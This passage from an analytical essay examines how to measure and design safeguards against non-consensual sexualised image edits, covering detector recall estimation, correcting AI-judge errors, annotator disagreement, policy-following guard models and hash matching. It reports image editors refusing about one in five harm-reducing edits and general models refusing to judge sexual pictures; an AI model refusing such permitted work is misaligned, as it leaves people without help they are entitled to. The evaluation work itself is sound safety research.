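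Fontana and colleagues write that missed cases are "likely limited, given the model's very low false-negative rate". That rate comes from the balanced sample, so it doesn't support the conclusion. The sample is compatible with a detector that misses anywhere from almost none to most of the abuse. The published prevalence of about 3% is best read as the share they found, and the true share could be more than twice as high.

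The ranges in the table account only for chance in which 100 unflagged conversations were picked. They treat the human labels as correct, although one person confirmed the 1,526 cases while three people voted on the sample.

A larger sample would narrow the range. If the true miss rate is 1%, labelling about 6,100 unflagged conversations would measure it to within a quarter of a percentage point and place recall between roughly 72% and 81%. Fontana and colleagues used a single reviewer for the flagged cases to limit people's exposure to disturbing material. Unflagged conversations are mostly harmless, so labelling them would take more time but expose reviewers to less of it per case.

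### Sampling more efficiently

Dobi and colleagues describe a way to need fewer labels. Pinterest gives each item j a sampling weight

wⱼ = Cⱼ × (sⱼ + ε)

where Cⱼ is the number of views, sⱼ is a risk score from an existing safety model, and ε is a small constant that gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance of selection. An item's chance of being drawn, pⱼ, is proportional to its weight. A language model then labels each drawn item as a violation (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0), and the estimated share of views that went to violations is

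Σ (CᵢYᵢ / pᵢ) / Σ (Cᵢ / pᵢ)

Dividing by pᵢ corrects for the uneven sampling. If one item was a hundred times as likely to be drawn as another with equal views, it counts a hundredth as much. The risk score affects which items people or models review, but not whether those items count as violations.

Using a nudity score as the risk score would not bias the estimate, but it would make the estimate less precise. Costume pictures score low, so the sample would include few of them and each would have a large weight. One more or one fewer could change the estimate a lot. Raising ε would reduce this problem by drawing more low-scoring pictures.

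Weighting by views works better for measuring unwanted exposure than for measuring NSII. A picture that 10,000 people saw counts 10,000 times as much as one that a single person saw, even though that person might be the victim's employer. To measure harm to the people pictured, testers could count every picture equally.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Labelling thousands of cases by hand is expensive, so companies increasingly use an AI judge. Pinterest has run its system daily for more than a year and reports that labelling with a language model costs less than a tenth as much as human review. The judge makes mistakes, but a formula can correct the total if the judge's error rates are known.

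Let θ be the true share of positive cases, r the judge's recall, and f its false-positive rate, the share of negative cases that it flags. The share that the judge flags is then

p = rθ + f(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (r − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator (1978), which epidemiologists use for imperfect screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) apply it to AI judges. People label a smaller calibration set to estimate r and f, and the confidence interval has to reflect the uncertainty in those estimates too.

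False positives matter most when the harm is rare. In an example from Dobi and colleagues, a violation makes up 0.1% of views and a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else, so about half of what the judge flags is a mistake. Pinterest reports the uncorrected figure by default and corrects it once the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured share.

The calibration set must give the right r and f for the full collection, and a sample like Fontana and colleagues' would not. With 58 confirmed cases among the 100 flagged conversations and one among the 100 unflagged, r looks like 0.98 and f looks like 42/141, or 0.30. The model flagged 5.3% of the full collection, so the formula gives

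θ = (0.053 − 0.30) / (0.98 − 0.30) = −0.36

A prevalence of minus 36% is impossible. The balanced sample contains far too many flagged conversations, which inflates both rates. Weighting each conversation by the number it represents lowers f to about 0.023 and r to 0.76, and the formula then gives 4.0%, in line with the table. Lee and colleagues' method works even if positive cases are much more common in the calibration set than elsewhere, but testers who choose cases by the judge's verdicts need to reweight them. Fontana and colleagues did not need the formula to remove false positives, because a person had reviewed every flag.

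A sound calibration set may stop being valid when the judge is used on different material. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared how accurately two language models answered biology questions. One model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but an AI judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used one calibration set for both models put it 33 points behind. The judge was much worse at grading that model's answers than the other's, so error rates that suited one model were wrong for the other.

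The formula divides by r − f, which magnifies any such mismatch when the judge is barely better than guessing. Fiedler recommends reporting r − f for each model, along with the difference between models. The estimate was more reliable with separate calibration sets and a method that relies less on a weak judge, but it was still sometimes wrong.

The same problem arises when a company compares an image generator before and after a safety change. In the earlier example where users switched from nude to clothed pictures, recall on the harm fell from 0.41 to 0.11. If the company corrected the later count with the old recall, it would still report a large fall in harmful images that had not happened. It would have to label new cases after the change to discover the drop in recall.

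Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the same error rates to test whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. If the limit is 5% and the judge has a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.02, the judge would flag 5.9% of the outputs from a model exactly at the limit. A model passes only if its flagged rate is below 5.9% by a margin that grows as the calibration set shrinks. Feng and colleagues tried the method on toxic comments and hate speech, among other data. They found that a weak judge can make the test less informative than using the small human-labelled set alone, and warn that any bias in the human labels carries over into the result.

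### What annotators disagree about

All these corrections assume the human label is correct, but that label is usually a majority vote, and the minority votes can also be informative.

Fontana and colleagues' three annotators sometimes disagreed because an image or part of the conversation was missing, or because they couldn't tell whether a picture showed a real person. More information could settle those cases, but not the disagreements about whether a picture was intimate, which require someone to decide what the definition should say.

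Chen and colleagues' definition was incomplete. Their instructions didn't cover edits that added a short description of something the sentence had already named. One annotator thought that 32 of 46 such edits changed the claim, while the other two almost never did. A majority vote would have hidden this gap in the instructions. The researchers dropped these edits from the test.

Harm ratings can also differ between demographic groups. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) asked people from different groups to rate how harmful AI-generated pictures were to themselves and to others, on a scale from 0 to 4. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) gives the example of a picture of a stubbed toe, for which the most common score was 2 among white men and 3 among white women. A picture meant to show a person with schizophrenia got a 1 from some groups and a 4 from others. Only a few people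 from each group rated any one picture, so these examples don't show how much the groups differ in general.

In *Just a strange pic* (2025), women gave pictures higher harm scores than men did. Women's scores for harm to themselves and harm to others were also closer together than men's. Many of the pictures sexualised women, but removing 350 sexual and gender-related pictures left this second difference between women and men almost unchanged, so the subject of the pictures doesn't seem to explain it.

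A majority vote among annotators can turn a minority's objection into a negative label. If one annotator in three considers a costume picture sexualised, the picture is labelled harmless, and a detector that doesn't flag it is scored as correct. Testers can keep the individual labels and calculate recall separately for each annotator or group. If a detector had a recall of 0.9 against men's labels and 0.6 against women's, a single overall figure would hide the gap.

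### When the labels share the detector's fault

None of these tests can find a harm that the definition leaves out. If annotators in the first section's example labelled nudity instead of NSII, they would mark the 568 missed pictures without nudity as negative, and the results would not count them as misses. A larger sample and a careful correction would make the estimate for nudity more precise but would still leave those pictures out.

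A broader definition still excludes some cases. Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests, so neither their estimate nor the 474 possible misses include cases where Grok sexualised someone without an explicit request. The estimate also excludes the removal of a hijab, unless the edit was sexual too.

Testers can check whether a set of labels can show that a filter measures only a proxy. Chen and colleagues took four public collections of paired answers, with the better answer in each pair labelled. They built programs that used only surface features such as length and punctuation. The programs picked the preferred answer in 55% to 67% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A judge that agreed with the labels that often might have learned nothing about quality.

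The equivalent test for a nudity filter is to measure how well the area of bare skin alone predicts the human labels. If it predicts nearly all of them, a detector's agreement with those labels can't show that the detector recognises anything beyond skin. Either the annotators used too narrow a definition of harm, or the sample contained too few images of clothed victims and harmless nudity. Adding such images and repeating the labelling would help to show which.

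The company also needs to check the definition itself against evidence from outside the test. Complaints from people in the pictures are useful because they don't depend on the company's definition. If these people often complain about pictures that annotators labelled harmless, the company should reconsider the definition and have the sample relabelled. A lack of complaints is weaker evidence, since many people never learn that someone has made a picture of them.

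## Designing a signal closer to the harm

A photo-editing service has much more information than a nudity detector uses. When the man in the first section's example uploads the photograph of his colleague, the service has the original, his request, his account's history, any earlier edits and the finished costume picture. It could use this information to enforce a rule closer to the harm, refusing any edit that sexualises a real person unless something shows that the person agreed.

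The service would need a separate check for each of these conditions. Suppose each check is right for 90% of harmful edits, and the checks make their mistakes independently. All three are then right for 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of harmful edits. That is far better than the 41% the nudity filter caught in the earlier invented example, but each additional condition would lower the percentage. The service can raise it by assuming that a condition holds unless there is evidence against it, though it will then refuse more harmless edits.

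### The person and the requester

An uploaded photograph of a person usually shows someone real, but people can't always tell whether it does. Fontana and colleagues' annotators also disagreed about whether an original and its edit showed the same individual. A service could compare faces with a database of public figures, but that would leave out many victims. In the Grok study, the model used to describe the people targeted classed 22.7% of them as private individuals, though this share is rough because its labels for people's public roles were right only 52% of the time. Adding private individuals to the database would mean collecting face data from people who may never have used the service.

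Treating every photorealistic person as real is simpler and requires no personal data. The service would then refuse some harmless requests, such as a fashion company's request to put lingerie on an AI-generated model, unless it offered such companies an exception.

Who is asking matters because people can agree to edits of themselves. Few of the users in the confirmed cases on X claimed to be the person pictured, so a rule against sexualising anyone other than the user would have covered 96% of those cases. But anyone can type such a claim, and more people would do so if it unlocked the edit. A live camera check that compares the user's face with the photograph would provide stronger evidence. However, it could still mistake one person for another who looks similar, would require face data from the user, and would turn away a photographer whose model had agreed.

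The account's history helps too. Fontana and colleagues found that 170 of the 839 users had more than one confirmed case, and these 170 accounted for 56.2% of all cases. If X had suspended every user immediately after their first case in the sample, it would have prevented 687 of the 1,526 cases, or 45%, provided nobody opened a new account. To use this history, a service has to keep a record of people's sexual requests, and a wrong entry could count against someone for years.

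### What the edits change

A filter needs the request, the original image and the result together to evaluate an edit. For example, a user may attach a second picture and ask Grok to copy the outfit from it, without using any sexual words.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, tested whether editing systems take both the picture and the instruction into account. They paired 660 safe and unsafe pictures with nine fixed instructions. Three were for neutral edits (such as improving the image quality), three for edits that would reduce harm (such as blurring private details), and three for edits that would increase it.

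Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image refused 87.1% of the harmful instructions, but only 24.2% of the neutral instructions paired with unsafe pictures. For OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini, the figures were 81.6% and 22.4%. The low refusal rates for neutral instructions may be acceptable, since brightening a violent photograph may do no new harm. But when the instruction was harmful, the refusal rates for safe and unsafe pictures differed by less than half a percentage point, which suggests that the decision depended mostly on the instruction's wording.

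Sexual pictures were the main exception. Across all nine instructions, OpenAI's model allowed 60.4% of edits to safe pictures in that category and 14.8% to unsafe ones. Yang and colleagues think this reflects years of work on NSFW classifiers. Such a classifier helps when the uploaded picture is already sexual, but the costume picture began as an ordinary photograph. Both systems are older or smaller than the companies' best current ones, so newer systems may combine the two kinds of evidence better.

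Small edits can also add up. Let s(x) be a score for how sexualised a picture is, x₀ the uploaded photograph, and xₜ the result after t edits. A filter that compares each result with the previous one refuses an edit if

s(xₜ) − s(xₜ₋₁) > τ

Ten edits that each raise the score by slightly less than τ would all pass, although together they raise it by almost 10τ. The filter can avoid this by comparing every result with the original and refusing if s(xₜ) − s(x₀) > τ. It also needs a limit on s(xₜ) itself, because an edit to an already revealing photograph may change the score very little.

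Fontana and colleagues describe much of the abuse on X as incremental and recommend safeguards that check the whole conversation. This reduces privacy, since the service must keep the original while the editing continues. Some users will also be confused by a refusal, because the last change they asked for was trivial and the problem lay in the earlier ones.

### When consent is unknown

The service will rarely know whether the person pictured agreed. It could refuse sexualised edits unless it has evidence of agreement, or refuse them only if it has evidence of an objection. These two rules lead to different decisions only when the service has no evidence either way. The second would allow the costume picture, because the woman didn't know about it and so couldn't object.

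The first version seems right for sexualised edits of real people. A user who has permission can supply evidence and try again, but the service can't undo an edit that someone has already shared. The same rule would be bad for edits in general, because people don't usually get signed permission from every relative before brightening a family photograph. The check for sexualisation therefore decides who has to supply evidence, and its false alarms matter a great deal because they place that requirement on people making ordinary edits.

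In the earlier example, 1,000 of the 100,000 images were NSII, and the three checks would catch about 730 of them. Yang and colleagues also tried harmless instructions on 200 ordinary photographs, which lets us estimate the false alarms. OpenAI's model refused 0.7% of these edits and Gemini 3.6%. At the lower rate, the new filter would wrongly refuse about 690 of the other 99,000 edits, so roughly half of its refusals would be correct. At the higher rate, it would wrongly refuse about 3,560, and only 17% of its refusals would be correct. Both precisions are better than the nudity filter's 6%, but the higher rate of false alarms would frustrate many users.

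### Guards that apply a written policy

Some vision-language checkers, often called guards, accept a whole written policy, so a developer can change the rule without training a new model. An early system, Bao, Wang and colleagues' *VMODA* (2025), has a vision-language model describe the picture and then checks the descriptions against a platform's rules. General-purpose models sometimes refuse to judge sexual pictures, and VMODA's developers had to work around this.

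Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEVISION*, trained a guard model in two sizes. The larger, with 8 billion parameters, classified 92.0% of pictures correctly on their main dataset and 91.3% on a smaller, hand-labelled dataset. GPT-4o scored 83.4% and 75.8%.

They also tested the larger guard on eight categories they describe as new: alcohol, blood, bullying, cocaine, fire, guns, gambling and cults. Given a written definition and four text examples, it did about as well as general-purpose models and much better than two other specialised guards. But the definitions of its original categories already mention alcohol, drugs, guns, bullying and fires, so at least five of the eight were not entirely new. The smaller 2-billion-parameter version tended to keep using its original categories even when the prompt defined new ones.

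Adding a category also doesn't test whether a guard will allow something it has learned to block. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark of 265 pictures and 28 policies for settings such as social media, a lingerie shop and medical education. Almost every picture breaks some policies but not others, and the guard should block half of the resulting 2,000 cases.

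Three AI models first recorded facts about each picture, such as exposed genitals or a medical setting, and a majority vote settled disagreements. Fixed rules then turned these facts into a verdict for each policy. Song and colleagues calculate the benchmark's Policy Shift Score from pairs of cases with the same picture but different correct verdicts. A guard gets credit for a pair only if it judges both cases correctly.

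The table shows averages over the whole benchmark. Its first two rows are calculations for two guards that ignore the policy.

| Guard | F1 (%) | Policy Shift Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 66.7 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 36.1 | 4.5 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
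| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (untrained base of PolicyShiftGuard-7B) | 20.6 | 4.8 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner-VL-3B has a respectable F1 but got both verdicts right in only 3.2% of pairs, far less often than random guessing would. It nearly always gave the same verdict under both policies, so it was relying on what it had learned about the picture. The other specialised guards did little better. The general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google followed the policy more often, but still failed on about half the pairs.

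PolicyShiftGuard did better because its training included such pairs. Let q⁺ be a picture with a policy that blocks it, q⁻ the same picture with a policy that allows it, and s the model's score for "unsafe". One part of the training penalty is

max(0, m − [s(q⁺) − s(q⁻)])

This term is zero only when the score under the blocking policy is higher by at least the margin m. If the two scores are equal, the model incurs the full penalty m, however well it recognises nudity. Without the term, the average F1 of the 7-billion-parameter version fell from 76.9% to 59.2%.

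Half of the benchmark uses policies absent from training. The larger version's Policy Shift Score was almost as high on these policies as on familiar ones (70.4% against 73.8%), but its accuracy fell from 86% to 70%. The 3-billion-parameter version's Policy Shift Score dropped from 79.0% to 50.5%. This and the SafeVision result suggest that small guards rely more on patterns learned in training, which is a drawback because they are cheaper and faster to run.

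Only 66 of the 1,000 cases with unfamiliar policies concern sexual content, so there is less evidence about it. None of the ten facts recorded for that category is about consent or who the person is. The general social-media policy blocks sexually suggestive acts and allows swimwear, so it might block the costume picture because of the pose but would allow a bikini edit of the same woman. A developer could add facts about consent from the service's records. The guard would then have to change its verdict when the facts change but the policy doesn't, which the benchmark does not test.

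### Instructions or examples

A company can also convey a policy by giving the model past decisions. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, compared this with giving models a written policy, using 4,000 Bluesky posts that members of the team had labelled by hand. To test the written policy, they gave models up to three parts of Bluesky's policy: short descriptions of the labels, the reasons behind them, and detailed rules with exceptions. To test past decisions, they gave models ten moderated posts per label and ten safe posts.

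On 1,000 random posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, reached an F1 of 0.60 with instructions and 0.59 with examples. Only about 27 of these posts were unsafe, too few to tell which approach is better. Both appear to beat Bluesky's own moderation system, which had an F1 of 0.22 because it missed most of the unsafe posts.

Adding examples made labelling slower and more expensive. Gemma 4, an openly released model, ran about 6.5 times slower with them, and the bill for labelling the whole benchmark was 2.7 times higher for Gemini 3.5 and 32 times higher for GPT-5.6. Typical cases of each label worked best, while the past posts most similar to the one under review made models flag too much, often as rude. Past decisions also include mistakes, and the team's annotators judged that about 16% of a sample of posts Bluesky had labelled were safe.

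Written instructions therefore look like the better default. Adding detail to them roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%.

This study also found that instructions could not fully override behaviour learned in training. Llama Guard 4's F1 on the random posts was 0.14 with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy, while the general model Meta built it from reached 0.44 with that policy. Shieldstral, another guard, trained to accept different policies, flagged 34% of the random posts.

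### Reports, hash matching and limits on editing

None of these guards can detect whether somebody objects to a picture. The people in it can report it, but that only helps if they know about the picture and someone acts on the report.

Fontana and colleagues describe a 2024 audit of X in which researchers reported pictures either as non-consensual sexual content or as copyright violations. X quickly removed the pictures reported for copyright, but within three weeks it had removed none of those reported as non-consensual. X was clearly able to remove pictures, so the difference probably lay in its procedures and legal incentives. Copyright claims don't help everyone, because the copyright in a photograph usually belongs to whoever took it. The audit predates the US requirement to remove reported pictures within 48 hours, so X may respond faster now.

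Sites also differ in how they respond to removal requests. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) describes one site that appears to ignore requests and gives people no formal way to make them, and another that generally seems to comply. On a third, the message board 4chan, posts disappear within days, so a request probably comes too late to make much difference. Most victims don't go to the police, according to *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation* (2026), which also cites a study in which volunteers who tried to report non-consensual pornography ran into obstacles.

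Hash matching lets one report cover later copies of the same picture. Software turns the picture into a short string of bits, called a hash, that changes little when someone resizes or compresses the picture. A site compares the hash of each upload, h(x), with the hashes h(y) on a list of reported pictures, and flags the upload if

d(h(x), h(y)) ≤ k

where d counts the bits that differ. A larger k catches more altered copies but produces more false matches. StopNCII.org, a service for victims, calculates the hash on the person's own device and shares only the hash with participating companies, so the victim doesn't have to send the picture to anyone.

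A hash match shows only that someone has reported that picture. A new edit of the same woman usually has a different hash, so an image generator can keep producing pictures that aren't on the list. Someone could also report a lawful picture to suppress it, and moderators who have only the hash can't check what the picture shows.

A service could act earlier by refusing every sexualised edit of an uploaded photograph of a person, whoever asks. It would then need no evidence of consent or identity, and the woman in the costume picture would be protected without having to discover the picture first. This would inconvenience people who want such pictures of themselves and businesses such as lingerie shops. I expect most general-purpose services would accept that, but even with a better classifier they would still have to decide whom to inconvenience.

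People can also try to protect their own photographs by adding faint noise that disrupts later edits. *BODYBENCH* (2026) tested such defences on 648 synthetic pictures of clothed adults and warns that success on current editing tests may not mean protection from real abuse. The noise also does not protect photographs already online.

### Ten requirements from Perspective's closure

All these signals need maintenance after launch. Hartmann and colleagues drew ten requirements, five technical (T1–T5) and five for governance (G1–G5), from Perspective's failures and upcoming closure. The table groups them by the problem they would prevent.

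| Problem | Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can repeat an old measurement | T1 Reproducibility | A fixed, citable version of the model, data and metric |
| | G5 Sustainability | Funding from several institutions, so that one can leave |
| People use a score for something it doesn't measure | T2 Validity | A stated construct, and the conditions under which it applies |
| | T3 Contextuality | Information about the speaker, the target and earlier messages |
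| | T4 Uncertainty | A score that reflects how far people agree |
| Errors hurt some groups unnoticed | T5 Multilinguality | Separate tests and results for each language |
| | G2 Transparency | Model weights, training data and annotation rules open to outside audit |
| | G3 Legitimacy | A definition written with affected communities, including their disagreements |
| A tool's mistakes go uncorrected | G1 Independence | An open-source tool, separate from vendors and from what it evaluates |
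| | G4 Accountability | Continuous audits by outsiders, with published findings and fixes |

Hartmann and colleagues regard T3 as specific to abusive language, but it matters just as much for sexualised edits. They advise that a tool should report missing context rather than give a score as if context didn't matter, and a missing consent record is a good example.

Guards with written policies make T1 harder to meet in one respect, because a company can change what counts as harm by editing a sentence in the prompt, and its new figures will then no longer be comparable with its old ones. Hartmann and colleagues note that developers track versions of these prompts no more carefully than they tracked versions of models. They also judge that no available text classifier meets both T1 and T2. The technical part of T1 isn't difficult, since a widely used collection of language-model tests already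 gives each test a version number and logs every breaking change.

G1 addresses the circular use of Perspective, in which one tool filtered training text and then graded the resulting models. The same problem can arise within a single project. Xu and colleagues cleaned SafeVision's training data by having four models, including SafeVision itself, vote on whether each picture fitted its category. SafeVision's vote gained weight with each round, so a picture it misjudged could drop out of the data because of that mistake. If the cleaning also covered the test pictures, the 92.0% partly measures SafeVision's agreement with itself. The 91.3% on the hand-labelled set is more convincing.

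An editing service that follows this rule would not use its own guard to count the abuse that the guard missed. A second guard from another company may not be enough, because both may have been trained on the same labels. The blind human labels and victims' complaints discussed in the previous section are a better check.

### Objections to broader signals

The earlier argument for a narrow line was that broad rules block too much, and Yang and colleagues provide some support for it. When a picture was unsafe, Gemini and OpenAI's model each refused about one in five instructions meant to reduce the harm, such as blurring sensitive details. A woman who wanted to hide her face in an abusive picture before showing it to a lawyer might be refused. The Bluesky experiment suggests that detailed exceptions can reduce this problem, but someone has to think of them first.

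Broader rules also leave more to the judgement of whoever applies them, and make decisions harder to contest. Majumdar and colleagues found that when two models given the same Bluesky policy reached different verdicts, the models often cited different rules. Two of the researchers then chose the better verdict in each case, but their agreement with each other was only fair (Cohen's kappa 0.27). When the models disagreed over whether a post was rude or safe, the researchers agreed on the better verdict 40% of the time. They read the posts without the surrounding conversation, which probably made agreement harder.

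This is a serious objection to a rule against "degrading" pictures, but a weaker one to a rule with separate conditions, because the service can tell a refused user which condition led to the refusal. A user who has the person's permission can then supply it, and one who uploaded a drawing can point that out. The service will still have to judge whether an edit sexualises someone, so published examples and appeals to a human reviewer are most needed for that condition.

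The surveillance objection is harder to answer. Face checks, stored originals and records of sexual requests could leak, or reach the police or an abusive partner. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that T3 and G2 both increase the personal data held about authors, targets and annotators, and that the people affected are among the least able to bear the risk. A service can avoid much of this risk by treating every photorealistic person as real, deleting originals when the editing ends, and asking for evidence of consent only when an edit is sexualised. If it can't protect that evidence, it would do better to refuse all sexualised edits of photorealistic people.

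Even a better proxy can miss the harm. A signed form doesn't prove consent, because someone may have signed it under pressure. A face check identifies the person at the camera but can't show who is standing behind it. The rule in this section also doesn't cover the woman whose hijab a chatbot edited out, since that edit need not be sexual. A service could add a condition for edits that uncover what a person chose to cover, but it would have to decide how to treat hats and coats.

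Proxies can be compared by how much harm they miss. Comparing an edited picture with the original can catch changes of costume and pose that a nudity score misses, and it should keep working if users switch garments. A user's proof of identity or a victim's report adds information that the picture doesn't contain. None of these signals can establish that an unreported picture was consensual, so a service still has to decide what to do when consent is unknown.

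These checks also work only on services that adopt them. Ding and colleagues report that people have made tens of thousands of variants of openly released image models to produce non-consensual intimate images. Anyone who runs such a model on their own computer can leave out all of the checks. When Reddit banned a forum for sexual deepfakes in 2018, many of its members moved to a dedicated site, which hosted the pictures and helped people make more.
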